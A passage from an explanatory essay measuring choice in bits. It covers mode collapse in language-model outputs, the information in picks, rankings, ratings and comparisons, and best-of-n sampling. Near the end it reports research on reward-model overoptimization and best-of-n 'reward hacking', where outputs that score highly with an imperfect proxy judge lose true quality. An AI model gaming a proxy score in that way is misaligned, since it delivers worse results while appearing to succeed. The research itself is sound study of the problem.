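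The entropy is the average of these gains, weighted by the menu's shares, so it equals the average gain from a pick when customers want the three ideas in the same proportions as the menu offers them. If they want all three equally often, the average gain is 2.14 bits. This is more than the 1.58 bits (log2 3) needed to name one of three ideas, and the difference of 0.55 bits measures how badly the menu's proportions match what customers want.

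| Question | Answer for this menu |
|---|---|
| How much can picking raise the probability of one particular proposal above that of a random pick? | 3 bits |
| How much can the pick reveal about which of the three ideas the customer wanted? | at most 1.58 bits |
| How much does picking add on average, if customers' wants match the menu's shares? | 1.06 bits |
| How much does picking add for a customer who wants the common idea? | 0.42 bits |

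### Likeness as a matter of degree

Hill numbers require us to sort the proposals into ideas, and they treat any two ideas as completely different. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed for machine learning, uses degrees of similarity instead. The calculation has four steps:

1. Score the similarity of every pair of options, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical.
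2. Put the scores for all n options in an n-by-n matrix and divide every entry by n.
3. Find the matrix's eigenvalues, a standard set of n numbers that describe its structure. Here they are never negative and always add up to 1, so they can take the place of the shares.
4. Calculate their entropy and take the exponential, as for the Hill number of order 1.

If similarity is all or nothing, the nonzero eigenvalues are the shares, as Pasarkar and Dieng proved, and the lamp menu has a Vendi score of 2.1, as before. If we score the six reading lamps as 0.9 similar to each other, the Vendi score rises to 2.9. If we treat the six as identical but score the three ideas as 0.5 similar to each other, it falls to 1.8. The score therefore depends heavily on the similarity function, which Friedman and Dieng leave to the user.

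To measure a person's pick, we have to define similarity by what that person cares about. If the six reading lamps differ in width and the customer has a narrow shelf, they may be six effective options. If he cares only about price and all eight lamps cost the same, he has one effective option and his pick supplies 0 bits.

Researchers usually measure similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts or images so that similar ones get similar numbers. Embedding scores don't always reflect the differences a chooser would notice. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a 2025 paper that had treated similarity scores above 0.8 as a sign that language models were converging on the same responses. It found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of responses to the same prompt scored above 0.8 even when they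 expressed different ideas. The original paper's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained.

Even without embeddings, the count depends on what we treat as an option. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the responses. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 when they included responses that gave several metaphors, but only 1.9 among responses that gave just one.

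The choice of formula also matters. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 diversity measures on collections that varied in the number of categories, how evenly items were spread among them, or how different the categories were. Several measures outperformed the most common one, the average distance between pairs, on all three tests.

### How varied are AI proposals?

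Mode collapse is a generator's tendency to return a few similar outputs when many different ones would be valid. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measured it by comparing exact words, which avoids the difficulties with similarity scores. The study gave 105 language models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each and asked for one-word answers. Oak made up 95 per cent of the trees named, and hammer 95 per cent of the tools. When the prompt was just "Pick a word", 46 per cent of the answers were "serendipity".

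People's answers vary more than models' do. For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models with American students' first responses from a study published in 2004. The most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers on average, but 36 per cent of the students'. In the 14 categories with full human data, counting one vote per model, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The comparison isn't exact, because the students were listing as many examples as they could, and the shared categories tend to have an obvious first answer.

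These figures pool many models, but a menu usually comes from one. Parikh's results for individual models suggest that options from a single model would be even more alike. Eight runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged about 1.6 different answers per category, and eight runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 1.2. Microsoft's Phi-4, whose answers were the least conventional in the study by a wide margin, gave about five.

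After mode collapse, someone who wants a rare idea can still add nearly 2 bits by choosing from four options. But if mode collapse reduces the idea's rate from once in 100 outputs to once in 10,000, the chance that the four options include it falls from about 4 per cent to 0.04 per cent. This loss shows up in the search bits.

Longer outputs can also resemble one another. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five combinations of models, with one model generating ideas and one categorising them. The default model gave the least diverse ideas in all five, including one in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the generator.

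*One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026) studied 73 websites that graduate students had built with AI for 73 different businesses. The marking scheme rewarded original designs that avoided a generic AI look. The order-2 Vendi score of the homepages was 12.0, and two indices based on clustering the designs gave 8.0 and 6.0. The effective number of business types was 21.6.

Boussioux and colleagues describe the businesses as roughly twice as diverse as the designs, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The first counts different types of business as wholly different, while the second counts designs that look somewhat alike as partly similar. The study shows that the designs were concentrated, but not how much of this the AI caused. It had no comparison group of websites built without AI, and small-business websites tend to look alike anyway. Also, not every student had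 to use Lovable, the recommended tool.

### Where the variety goes

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning and training on preferences between answers often follow.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of the openly released model Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. They generated 16 outputs per prompt and measured the average difference in meaning between them. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

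| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished assistants. Choosing among sixteen outputs nominally supplies up to 4 bits, but the finished assistants' sixteen outputs were about as diverse as two completely different ones. The wording often stayed varied while the meaning converged, so the options could look more diverse than they were.

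Karouzos and colleagues link the Think version's early loss of answer diversity to its training examples, which came from only two other models. Suppressing its written reasoning made it less accurate on hard tasks but didn't restore diversity.

Some of the lost variety was worth losing. On one set of programming problems, less than 10 per cent of the fall in variety remained when only correct answers were compared, so most of it came from eliminating mistakes. On a test of following precise instructions, 83 per cent of the fall remained under the same comparison. For stories, the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet an AI judge preferred the finished assistants' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. A reader might well prefer to choose from the less varied but better stories.

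Parikh's results also suggest that most of the loss of variety happens during supervised fine-tuning. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the average entropy of the one-word answers fell from 3.19 bits to 1.35 at that stage, or from about nine effective answers to two and a half. The later stages reduced it only to 1.09 bits. However, part of the first drop came from the model learning to answer questions at all, and the base model already tended to rank the popular answers highly.

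Larger models don't necessarily offer more variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) measured the variety of stories beginning "Once upon a time" written by models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Another model labelled eight features of each story, such as location and genre, and the measure of variety was the average entropy of those labels. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller base models, but with ordinary prompting, larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied stories than smaller ones.

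### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to ask for variety. When Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit", they named 12 different fruits instead of 4. But durian made up 44 per cent of the answers, and the top three fruits made up 84 per cent, so the request mostly replaced one set of common answers with another.

Asking for several different answers at once works better, because the model can see what it has already written. When Springer and colleagues asked for 2, 8 or 32 stories at a time, variety increased, but the instruction-tuned models' stories were still less varied than those of their base models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased measured diversity. This counts only partly against Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone, because a measurable improvement may still leave most of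 the gap.

A long list eventually becomes repetitive. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) proposes making one decision at a time, by asking for a short list of options and choosing one at random. For a lamp, four decisions, such as material and shape, with five options each would give 625 combinations.

Springer and colleagues also changed the training. They labelled the base model's training documents with topics, places and other features, so that it learned to produce a varied set of labels before writing. During fine-tuning, they trained it to write suitable responses but largely prevented it from learning the narrower range of labels in the fine-tuning data. In a 2.5-billion-parameter model, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the story-diversity score from 8.56 to 6.88, while their method kept it at 8.30, avoiding about 85 per cent of the loss. Average accuracy on standard tests was almost the same (62.3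 per cent against 62.4). However, the method works well only if the labels are present from the start of training, so only a model's developers can apply it, not someone choosing among its outputs.

Removing duplicates requires no retraining. In *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, Parsa and Rezaei (2026) used AI to look for weaknesses in ten scientific papers whose human reviewers had raised 178 issues. They first collected 512 criticisms per paper without removing repeats. These covered 80 of the 178 issues, but only 12.8 per cent of the criticisms were distinct, or about 66 per paper. Choosing one criticism for a paper therefore supplied closer to 6 bits than the nominal 9.

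They then rejected any criticism that resembled an earlier one, told the generator what to avoid and continued until they again had 512 per paper. Coverage rose to 140 issues. This took 3.6 times as many requests and 5.2 times as many tokens, because the generator had to produce 16,143 criticisms for 5,120 to be accepted. Stopping when new ideas became scarce cut the tokens by 92 per cent, but coverage weighted by seriousness fell from 85 to 66 per cent.

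Using different generators also increased coverage. On 93 papers, 32 criticisms from GPT-5.6 Sol covered 39 per cent of the issues, and 32 from a DeepSeek model covered 42 per cent. Together they covered 54 per cent, although some of that gain may come from having 64 criticisms instead of 32.

Removing duplicates from the lamp menu changes the count of bits. Suppose the customer wants a paper lantern, and one in eight of the generator's lamps is a paper lantern. Eight independent draws include one only 66 per cent of the time. If the generator instead keeps drawing until it has one lamp of each of the three kinds, the menu of three always includes a lantern. The customer's chance of getting one rises from 1/8 with a single draw to 1, a gain of 3 bits. Removing the duplicates supplies 1.42 of these bits by raising the lantern's share of the menu from an eighth to a third, and the customer's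 pick supplies the other 1.58.

A varied list of options may still be too long to use. Parsa and Rezaei found that the best 32 criticisms from a pool of 256 per paper could preserve the pool's full weighted coverage of 79 per cent. But choosing those 32 required knowing what the human reviewers had said. AI selectors that saw only the paper and the criticisms kept 40 to 44 per cent. These figures also depend on which model judges similarity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was used for the main results, matched 660 of 45,568 pairs of criticisms and issues, while a DeepSeek model using the same threshold matched eight.

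## Do rankings, ratings and comparisons carry more information than a single pick?

So far, the customer has responded to every menu by picking one lamp. He could instead rank all the lamps, rate each out of ten, or say which of two he prefers. Rankings and ratings can give the generator much more information about his taste than a pick can, but they can't get him a better lamp from the same menu.

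An answer with N possible values carries at most log2 N bits on average, so counting the possible answers gives the maximum for each kind of feedback. In the table, k is the number of options and R is the number of levels on the rating scale. The last column gives the selection bits when the target is the customer's favourite of the four lamps.

| Feedback | Possible answers | Ceiling in bits | Four lamps, R = 10 | Selection bits, at most |
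|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two of the lamps | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pick one | k | log2 k | 2 | 2 |
| Rank them all | k! | log2 k! | 4.6 | 2 |
| Rate them all | R^k | k log2 R | 13.3 | 2 |

A ranking can carry more information than a single pick because it amounts to a series of picks. Naming the favourite of four lamps takes 2 bits, naming the favourite of the remaining three takes 1.58, and choosing between the last two takes 1, which adds up to 4.58. The difference between a pick and a ranking grows quickly with the number of lamps. For 16 lamps, a pick carries at most 4 bits and a ranking at most about 44.

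### The same lamp from a longer answer

The lamp at the top of the customer's ranking is the one he would have picked. The order of the other three affects what he takes home only if the shop has sold out of his favourite. Ratings can do worse than a pick. If he gives his two best lamps 9 out of 10 and the shop tosses a coin between them, he gets his favourite only half the time, and his ratings supply 1 selection bit instead of 2.

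A series of comparisons can carry more information than the selection it produces. To find the best of four lamps, the customer can hold a knockout tournament, comparing A with B, then C with D, then the two winners. If every order of the lamps is equally likely beforehand, each answer has a 50% chance of going either way, so the three answers carry 3 bits. But the winner is the lamp he would have picked from all four, and that pick supplies only 2 selection bits. The third bit is the result of the first-round match that the eventual winner didn't play in. If A wins the tournament, he had to compare C with D to find A's opponent in the final, but it no longer matters which of them won.

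Three answers in a four-option knockout never settle the whole ranking, because three orders always remain possible, but three answers to other questions sometimes do. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) gives an example in which A beats B, C beats D, and then B beats C. If the judge is consistent, the order must be A, B, C, D. Six orders fit the first two answers, and B beats C in only one of them, so the third answer has a surprisal of log2 6, or 2.58 bits. A yes-or-no answer can carry more than 1 bit when it is surprising, because the 1-bit limit applies to the average over both possible answers. In this example, C would win the third comparison five times in six, and that answer would carry only 0.26 bits, so the average for the question is 0.65 bits.

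### When the extra bits improve something

The order below the top choice is useful when it changes what the generator proposes next. Suppose two of the four lamps have folding arms and two have rigid ones. The generator assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that the customer wants a folding arm above all else and that he doesn't care about arms.

Suppose a customer is choosing among four lamps, two with folding arms and two with rigid ones, and is equally likely to want a folding arm or not to care. If he wants one, he will always prefer the folding lamps. If he doesn't care, he will pick a folding lamp half the time, so picking one raises the probability that he wants a folding arm from 1/2 to 2/3. A customer who doesn't care would rank both folding lamps above both rigid ones only one time in six, so that ranking raises the probability from 1/2 to 6/7.

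He takes home the same lamp in both cases. But suppose the generator gives all its later lamps folding arms once it is 80 per cent sure he wants them. The ranking triggers this change, but the pick doesn't. If he does want a folding arm, the share of new lamps that have one doubles, which is 1 bit of improvement in every later proposal. If the shop throws his ranking away, or he never buys another lamp, the extra information produces no optimization.

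### Every kind of feedback as a choice

To compare such different kinds of feedback, we need one way of calculating what each reveals. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating all of them as choices from a set of options. They were writing about robots that have to infer a person's reward function from what the person does. They assume that people choose like the unreliable selector in soft best-of-n sampling, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the reward:

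P(person chooses c) = exp(β × r(c)) / sum of exp(β × r(option)) over all the options

Here r is the reward and β measures how reliably the person chooses well (a high β corresponds to a low temperature).

To use the formula, we have to decide which options the person had and what each one means for the robot's behaviour. In a comparison, both are obvious. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it alone. Switching it off makes it stay where it is, so the robot can infer that staying put was better than carrying on. The same applies to instructions. A robot that never moves obeys "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Counting the bits in an instruction is harder than counting the bits in a pick, because nobody has listed the things the person might have said. An untrodden carpet is also evidence of what the people in the house want,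 since they could have walked on it and didn't.

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that when the options are implicit, the robot may assume the wrong set and so draw the wrong conclusion from the choice.

Suppose the generator assigns equal probability to the customer wanting a folding arm and wanting a rigid one. He values a lamp at 1 if it has the arm he wants and 0 otherwise. The generator shows him one lamp of each kind, identical except for the arm, and he chooses the folding one.

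1. With β = 1, a customer who wants a folding arm chooses that lamp with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73. One who wants a rigid arm chooses it with probability 0.27.
2. By Bayes' rule, we multiply each hypothesis's prior probability of 0.5 by these figures and rescale them to add up to 1. The probability that he wants a folding arm rises to 0.73.
3. The uncertainty about his taste falls from 1 bit to 0.84, so the answer has supplied 0.16 bits.

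With β = 3, the probability rises to 0.95 and the answer supplies 0.72 bits. If the generator then makes a lamp with a folding arm, it will be right 95 per cent of the time instead of half. The KL divergence between the new odds and the old is also 0.72 bits, so in this case the generator can use all the information to improve its proposal.

Before asking a question, the generator doesn't know what the answer will be, so it has to average over the possible answers. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, write the expected information gain as:

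information gain = average over answers of KL(beliefs after the answer ‖ beliefs before it)

Equivalently, the expected gain is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if we already knew the person's preferences. The first quantity can't exceed log2 of the number of possible answers, which gives the ceilings in the table. The formula also shows why real answers fall short of them. If the generator already assigns a 90 per cent probability to the customer wanting a folding arm, his answer is easy to predict, and with β = 3 the expected gain falls from 0.72 bits to 0.30. If he chooses carelessly, much of the uncertainty about his answer would remain even if we knew his preferences, so it is subtracted.

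### How far answers fall short

Ratings fall furthest short of the maximum information they could carry. In *How Many Bits Per Rating*, Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) measured the information in real ratings using data from people who rated the same items twice. If the two ratings are related only through the person's underlying preference, each carries at least as much information about that preference as it does about the other rating.

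| Scale | Ceiling per rating | Measured, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 bit | 0.42 bits |
| 6 points | 2.58 bits | 0.83 bits |
| 10 points | 3.32 bits | 0.81 bits |

Expanding the rating scale from six points to ten added no information. At 0.81 bits per rating, rating four lamps on a ten-point scale would supply about 3 bits, compared with a maximum of 13.3. The true figure may be higher because the method gives a lower bound.

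*Two is better than one* (2026) notes that people on online platforms tend to give high ratings to most things, which is one reason ratings can carry little information. If a customer gives 90 per cent of lamps full marks and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine scores, his ratings carry less than 0.8 bits each on average, even if he never makes a mistake.

Ratings of different options also tend to rise and fall together. A customer in a bad mood may rate every lamp two points lower, which changes all four ratings but not their order. Goldberger and Rudi, who study how to choose the best few items from a large pool, point out that ratings provide information about the pool's average quality and comparisons don't. Knowing the average doesn't help identify the best items. The first version of their method counted this information as an advantage of ratings, and they had to correct it.

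Finer scales also take people longer to use. Kluver and colleagues estimated that ten-point ratings still convey more information per second than two-point ratings, at 0.19 bits against 0.11. But that estimate counts only people who answer. *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (2026) calculates, from a set of film ratings, that a five-point scale collects more information than like/dislike only if it reduces responses by less than about 40 per cent. In a Netflix test, asking for stars cut responses by two-thirds, which would make like/dislike the better choice.

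A pick from a long menu can also carry far less information than its maximum. In *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, Saha and Gopalan (2018) studied how many rounds of feedback it takes to find a nearly best item when people choose each option with a probability proportional to its quality. They proved that, in the worst case, picking from k options takes about as many rounds as choosing between two, however large k is. A pick from 1,024 options can carry up to 10 bits and a choice between two only 1, but in this setting the longer menu doesn't substantially reduce the number of rounds needed.

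A larger menu tests more items at once, but each item wins less often, and the two effects cancel out. When 16 lamps are almost equally good, nobody can predict which one the customer will pick, so his pick has nearly 4 bits of uncertainty. But almost all of that uncertainty would remain even if we knew his taste perfectly, so the pick reveals very little about his taste.

Saha and Gopalan showed that having people rank their top m options, instead of naming only the winner, can cut the number of rounds by a factor of about m. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) reports the same pattern when the aim is to rank every item.

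### Demonstrations against comparisons

A customer could also show the generator what he wants by designing a lamp himself. Robot researchers call this a demonstration, and it seems to carry a lot of information because the person chooses from every possible option. In simulations, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the best feedback to ask for at first, and comparisons were better later for refining what the robot had learned.

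Ghosal and colleagues found that the most informative type of feedback depends on how reliably people choose. In simulated navigation tasks, demonstrations supplied the most information when the person was highly reliable, but comparisons supplied more when the person made many mistakes, even with the same β for both. They attribute this to unreliable demonstrators often doing things that reveal nothing about the goal, while a comparison can leave such options out.

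Suppose the customer wants a particular arm and a particular shade, and gives a lamp one point for each. All four combinations of arm and shade are equally likely to be his favourite. He assembles a lamp from a catalogue that allows 32 designs. Four of these are working lamps, one for each combination, and the other 28 are useless to everybody and score no points. In the comparison, he chooses between two working lamps that differ only in the arm.

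| Feedback | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two lamps | 0.16 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Assemble a lamp | 0.11 bits | 1.36 bits |

With β = 1, he assembles a useless lamp two times in three, and that lamp gives the generator no information. With β = 3, he does so only 6 per cent of the time, and a working lamp gives evidence about both the arm and the shade.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. In the worked example, if the generator is set to β = 3 when the customer's true β is 1, it will assign 95 per cent probability to its inference about his taste after one answer, but that inference will be right only 73 per cent of the time. In a study with seven people, the researchers made the controls slip so that demonstrations would be difficult. Estimating β from each person's other answers improved what the system learned from demonstrations.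 It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The study is very small, but its result agrees with the simulations.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that all the comparisons a person could make would together leave fewer reward functions possible than all the demonstrations they could give. This is because a comparison can involve any two courses of action, while a demonstration can be compared only with alternatives that begin from the same starting point. The theorem doesn't measure how much each piece of feedback reveals. A single demonstration might rule out thousands of alternatives, and a person would need a great many comparisons to do the same.

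Different kinds of feedback also leave different parts of the reward uncertain. In a simulated grid, *MAVRL* (2026) found that demonstrations gave precise estimates along the routes the expert took but left large areas uncertain. Ratings identified the goal but gave little information about its surroundings, and stopping the agent showed mainly what to avoid. Combining the feedback made the estimate of the reward much more accurate. It can therefore be worth collecting two kinds of feedback together even when they carry the same number of bits.

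### Ratings against comparisons

Ratings can carry far more bits than the other formats in the table, but comparisons are often better for ordering items. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found that people's scores are typically noisier than their comparisons, although each comparison supplies at most 1 bit. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proved that, under its assumptions, which is better depends on how noisy each is, not on the number of items or answers.

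Ratings can also fail to distinguish items even when there is no noise. Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, imagine users who all agree on the order of n items but differ in strictness. Each user likes every item above a personal threshold and dislikes the rest. If two lamps are close in quality, only users whose thresholds lie between them will rate them differently, and nobody knows in advance which users those are.

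They proved that getting a nearly perfect ranking of n items takes a number of users proportional to n², while sorting the items by comparisons takes a number of answers proportional to n log n. For 100 items, ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 users versus about 660 comparisons. A perfect ranking would take infinitely many users on average, because some pairs of items are extremely close. The model favors comparisons, though, because it assumes anybody can tell which of two items is better, however small the difference.

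*Two is better than one* shows that giving two groups of users different like/dislike thresholds can rank items at least as well as giving everyone the same threshold, and usually better. For example, a shop might ask half its customers whether a lamp is acceptable and the other half whether it is excellent.

Asking how strong the preference is can also get more information from a comparison. Four possible answers, from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B", raise the maximum from 1 bit to 2. In *When Less Is More*, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) rank items by adding up the answers, so a strong preference counts for more than a weak one. But they proved that with enough answers, discarding the strengths can give a more accurate ranking.

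The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that, once we know which item a person prefers, the stated strength has the same distribution whether the true difference is tiny or huge. Under that assumption the strengths are noise, so removing them helps. If people say "strongly" more often when the difference is larger, the strengths carry information. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites earlier work in which graded comparisons outperformed binary ones, so a designer would do well to check which assumption fits the people answering.

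### Mixing them

Goldberger and Rudi combined thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings with comparisons to choose the best few of 10 to 160 items. In their simulations, ratings agreed with an item's true quality 75 per cent of the time and comparisons 85 per cent. The budget allowed only four ratings per item, and each comparison used as much of it as two or three ratings. They measured how far the total quality of the chosen items fell short of the highest possible total.

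Their method learned to use ratings first to find the promising items, then use most of the remaining budget to compare items near the cutoff. Using ratings alone made the shortfall between 1.34 and 15.9 times as large. Using comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture when each comparison used twice as much of the budget as a rating, but worse when it used three times as much. Splitting the budget equally between ratings and comparisons did worse than the full method in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29 per cent.

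Goldberger and Rudi also tested a short-sighted rule that chooses each question as if the final selection would follow immediately. Under this rule, an answer that can't change the current selection has no value. We counted the rest of the customer's ranking the same way when he was choosing a single lamp. This is correct for the last question, but before then it undervalues answers that show which question to ask next. Even when the rule was allowed to use Goldberger and Rudi's own method whenever no question had value under it, its shortfall was more than 30 per cent larger than their method's in 16 of the 24 settings.

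However, knowing someone's preferences more accurately doesn't guarantee a better result. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained simulated agents in ten environments, including walking robots and motorway driving, using six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of how good kinds of situation are, and comparisons between such descriptions. Other kinds of feedback often matched or beat ordinary comparisons, and the two based on descriptions generally did best. But a computer generated all the feedback from the true reward, and real people would find the descriptions hard to provide.

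Metz and colleagues then checked how closely each learned reward matched the true one, and found that this was only weakly related to how well the agents performed. In a task with a four-legged robot, the learned rewards matched the true reward closely, but the agents did poorly. The match was worse in a task with a humanoid robot, yet some agents performed almost as well as the expert.

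## How much do results improve as more samples are drawn?

Each further bit of selection takes twice as many samples, and results improve more slowly than the number of samples grows. Suppose a customer's ratings of AI-generated lamp designs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. On average, the best of four designs is 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, a rating of about 70. The best of 16 averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean (78), and the best of 1,000 averages 3.24 (92).

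These averages have no exact formula that works for every n. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares a dozen ways to compute them and recommends numerical integration. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives an approximate formula, (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4 standard deviations, that works for up to 100 million samples.

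A cruder upper bound, √(2 ln n), shows the trend more clearly. It is 1.18 × √(log2 n), where log2 n is the number of bits, so doubling the improvement takes roughly four times as many bits. Going from one lamp to two adds 0.56 standard deviations, from four to eight adds 0.39, and from 512 to 1,024 adds 0.21. The best of ten billion lamps averages 6.45 standard deviations above the mean, about twice as far as the best of 1,000.

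The spread of the samples matters as much as their number. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 10, the best of 1,000 lamps would average 63, and the customer would do better choosing from four lamps with the original spread. Mode collapse reduces the spread, so it also reduces how much the customer gains by choosing.

### Heavier and bounded tails

The best of four samples beats a fresh draw 80 per cent of the time, so on average it falls at the 80th percentile, however quality is measured. How much better the result is depends on the shape of the distribution of quality and, with many samples, mostly on its upper tail.

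The table gives the average quality of the best sample, in standard deviations above the mean, for four distributions of quality. In the heavy-tailed one (a Pareto distribution), doubling a threshold makes samples above it eight times rarer.

| Distribution of quality | Best of 4 (2 bits) | Best of 16 (4 bits) | Best of 1,000 (10 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with a fixed maximum | 1.04 | 1.53 | 1.73 |
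| Normal | 1.03 | 1.77 | 3.24 |
| Exponential | 1.08 | 2.38 | 6.49 |
| Heavy-tailed | 0.82 | 2.24 | 13.9 |

When quality has a fixed maximum, 16 samples already give most of the possible improvement. With an exponential distribution, each doubling of the number of samples eventually adds the same amount, about 0.69 standard deviations, so quality rises in proportion to bits. With the heavy-tailed distribution, each doubling multiplies the best value by about 1.26, so each doubling adds more than the last.

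Ten bits of selection can thus improve the result by 1.7 standard deviations or by 13.9, depending on the distribution's shape. With only four options, the gain is nearly the same for all four shapes, because so few samples rarely reach the tail. Someone choosing from a short menu needs to know how much the options vary, and can mostly ignore how good the best one in a thousand would be.

### Three curves

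All of this assumes that whoever picks can recognise the best sample. Research on language models distinguishes three quantities that depend on the number of samples. Coverage is the chance that at least one sample succeeds, whether or not anyone can tell which. The other two are the quality of the sample a perfect judge picks and the quality of the sample an imperfect judge picks. If answers are either right or wrong, coverage equals the perfect judge's success rate, because a perfect judge finds a right answer whenever there is one.

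Coverage is the chance that at least one of n samples solves a problem. If each sample succeeds independently with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which approaches 1 very quickly as n grows. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and found that average coverage across whole sets of problems rose much more slowly, and kept rising as the number of samples grew by four orders of magnitude.

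Coverage rises slowly because some problems are much harder than others. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 50 per cent of the time and the other half 0.1 per cent of the time. Ten samples give 50 per cent coverage, because they solve nearly all the easy problems and hardly any of the hard ones, and a thousand samples give 82 per cent. If every problem instead had the average success rate of about 25 per cent, ten samples would give 94 per cent coverage.

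*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that for one common family of difficulty distributions, the share of problems still unsolved after n samples eventually falls as n^(−a). The exponent a is smaller when more of the problems are very hard. Halving the failures then takes 1/a more bits of sampling. If a is 0.5, each halving takes two more bits, or four times as many samples.

For a perfect judge of graded quality, Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, prove that the average improvement is at most proportional to √(ln n) when quality has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. They also derive a simple rule for an imperfect judge:

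average quality ≈ mean + correlation × standard deviation × c × √(ln n)

The correlation is between the judge's scores and true quality, and c is a constant, at most √2 for a perfect judge. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 gets half the improvement that a perfect judge would, and one with a correlation of zero does no better than picking at random.

A poor judge needs many more samples to get the same improvement as a good one. If quality is normally distributed, a perfect judge choosing from four samples gains an average of 1.03 standard deviations. A judge whose ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality needs about 32 samples to gain as much, which is 5 bits of selection instead of 2.

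### When more samples make the result worse

The rule assumes that the judge is equally reliable about ordinary and outstanding samples. Zhang and He point out that judges are often less reliable about outstanding ones, because there are few examples to learn from and the differences between them are subtle. Best-of-n relies heavily on the judge's highest scores, so errors in those scores can make quality fall as n grows.

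Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model is a model trained to score outputs, usually to predict which ones people would prefer. They treated one large reward model as the true standard, used its judgements to train smaller "proxy" models, and picked the samples that the proxies scored highest. The true reward first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, they fitted the formula

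true reward = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(KL divergence)

The formula for the true reward is α × d − β × d², where d is the square root of the KL divergence, ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The first term grows roughly as √(ln n), as does the improvement when a perfect judge chooses among samples whose quality is normally distributed. The second term is proportional to the KL divergence, so each further doubling of n subtracts about the same amount. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. Drawing more samples beyond that point would raise the proxy score but lower the true reward.

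The formula describes the fall but doesn't explain it. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) offers an explanation for problems with right and wrong answers. A reward model picks a right answer only if the highest-scoring right answer scores above the highest-scoring wrong one. As n grows, both top scores come from further up the tails of their distributions, so the result depends more on those tails and less on the average scores of right and wrong answers.

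They find three regimes for very large n:

- If the right answers' tail dominates, accuracy approaches 100 per cent.
- If the wrong answers' tail dominates, accuracy approaches zero.
- If the two tails stay balanced, accuracy settles somewhere in between.

When both sets of scores follow normal distributions, the set with the wider spread dominates as more samples are drawn, even if its average is lower. If the spreads are equal, the set with the higher average dominates. The two sets stay balanced only if their distributions are identical, which should be rare.

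The effect of the first few samples depends on something else, namely whether a random right answer usually outscores a random wrong one. Combining the two conditions gives four possible patterns:

| Right answers usually score higher? | Dominant tail | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right answers | Rises towards 100% |
| Yes | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls towards zero |
| No | Right answers | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
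| No | Wrong answers | Falls towards zero |

In the second pattern, which Yano and colleagues call reward hacking, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly

n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

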